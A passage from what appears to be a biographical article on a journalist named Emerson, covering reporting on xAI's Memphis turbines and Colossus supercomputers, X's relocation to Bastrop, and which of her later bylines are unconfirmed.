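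Residents heard from xAI in person once, at a health department hearing in April 2025. According to ProPublica, xAI executive Brent Mayo read a statement about plans to meet the highest emissions standards and left before the public could speak. The company did not respond to ProPublica's question about how many turbines it was running.

In May the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that the first phase was now getting its 150 megawatts from the grid, with batteries as backup, and that the turbines that had powered it were being removed. The chamber had promoted the project from the start, so it was not a neutral source. Some of the turbines stayed, and in July the county gave xAI a permit to run 15 of them at the site.

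By then xAI was preparing a second supercomputer, Colossus 2, a few miles away near the Mississippi border. MLGW (2025) said on July 22 that it was supplying that site with only about half a megawatt under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. A year after Forbes reported the NDAs, the utility could talk about the project, but it referred questions about where the electricity would come from to xAI.

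Forbes also reported that X, Musk's social network, had moved its base from San Francisco to Bastrop, a small Texas town near Austin. Musk had said in July 2024 that X would move to Austin itself. Forbes learned of the move from court filings, where companies often have to state their main place of business because it can affect which courts may hear a case. A filing is better evidence than a post by Musk, though it does not show how many employees moved. Emerson's byline on this story is also unconfirmed.

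### Recent work and public statements

The May 2024 AGI House story is the latest that can be firmly credited to Emerson. Her current title and beat are unconfirmed, as are any bylines from 2025 and 2026. There is no known interview, talk or essay in which she gives her own opinion of AI or its risks.
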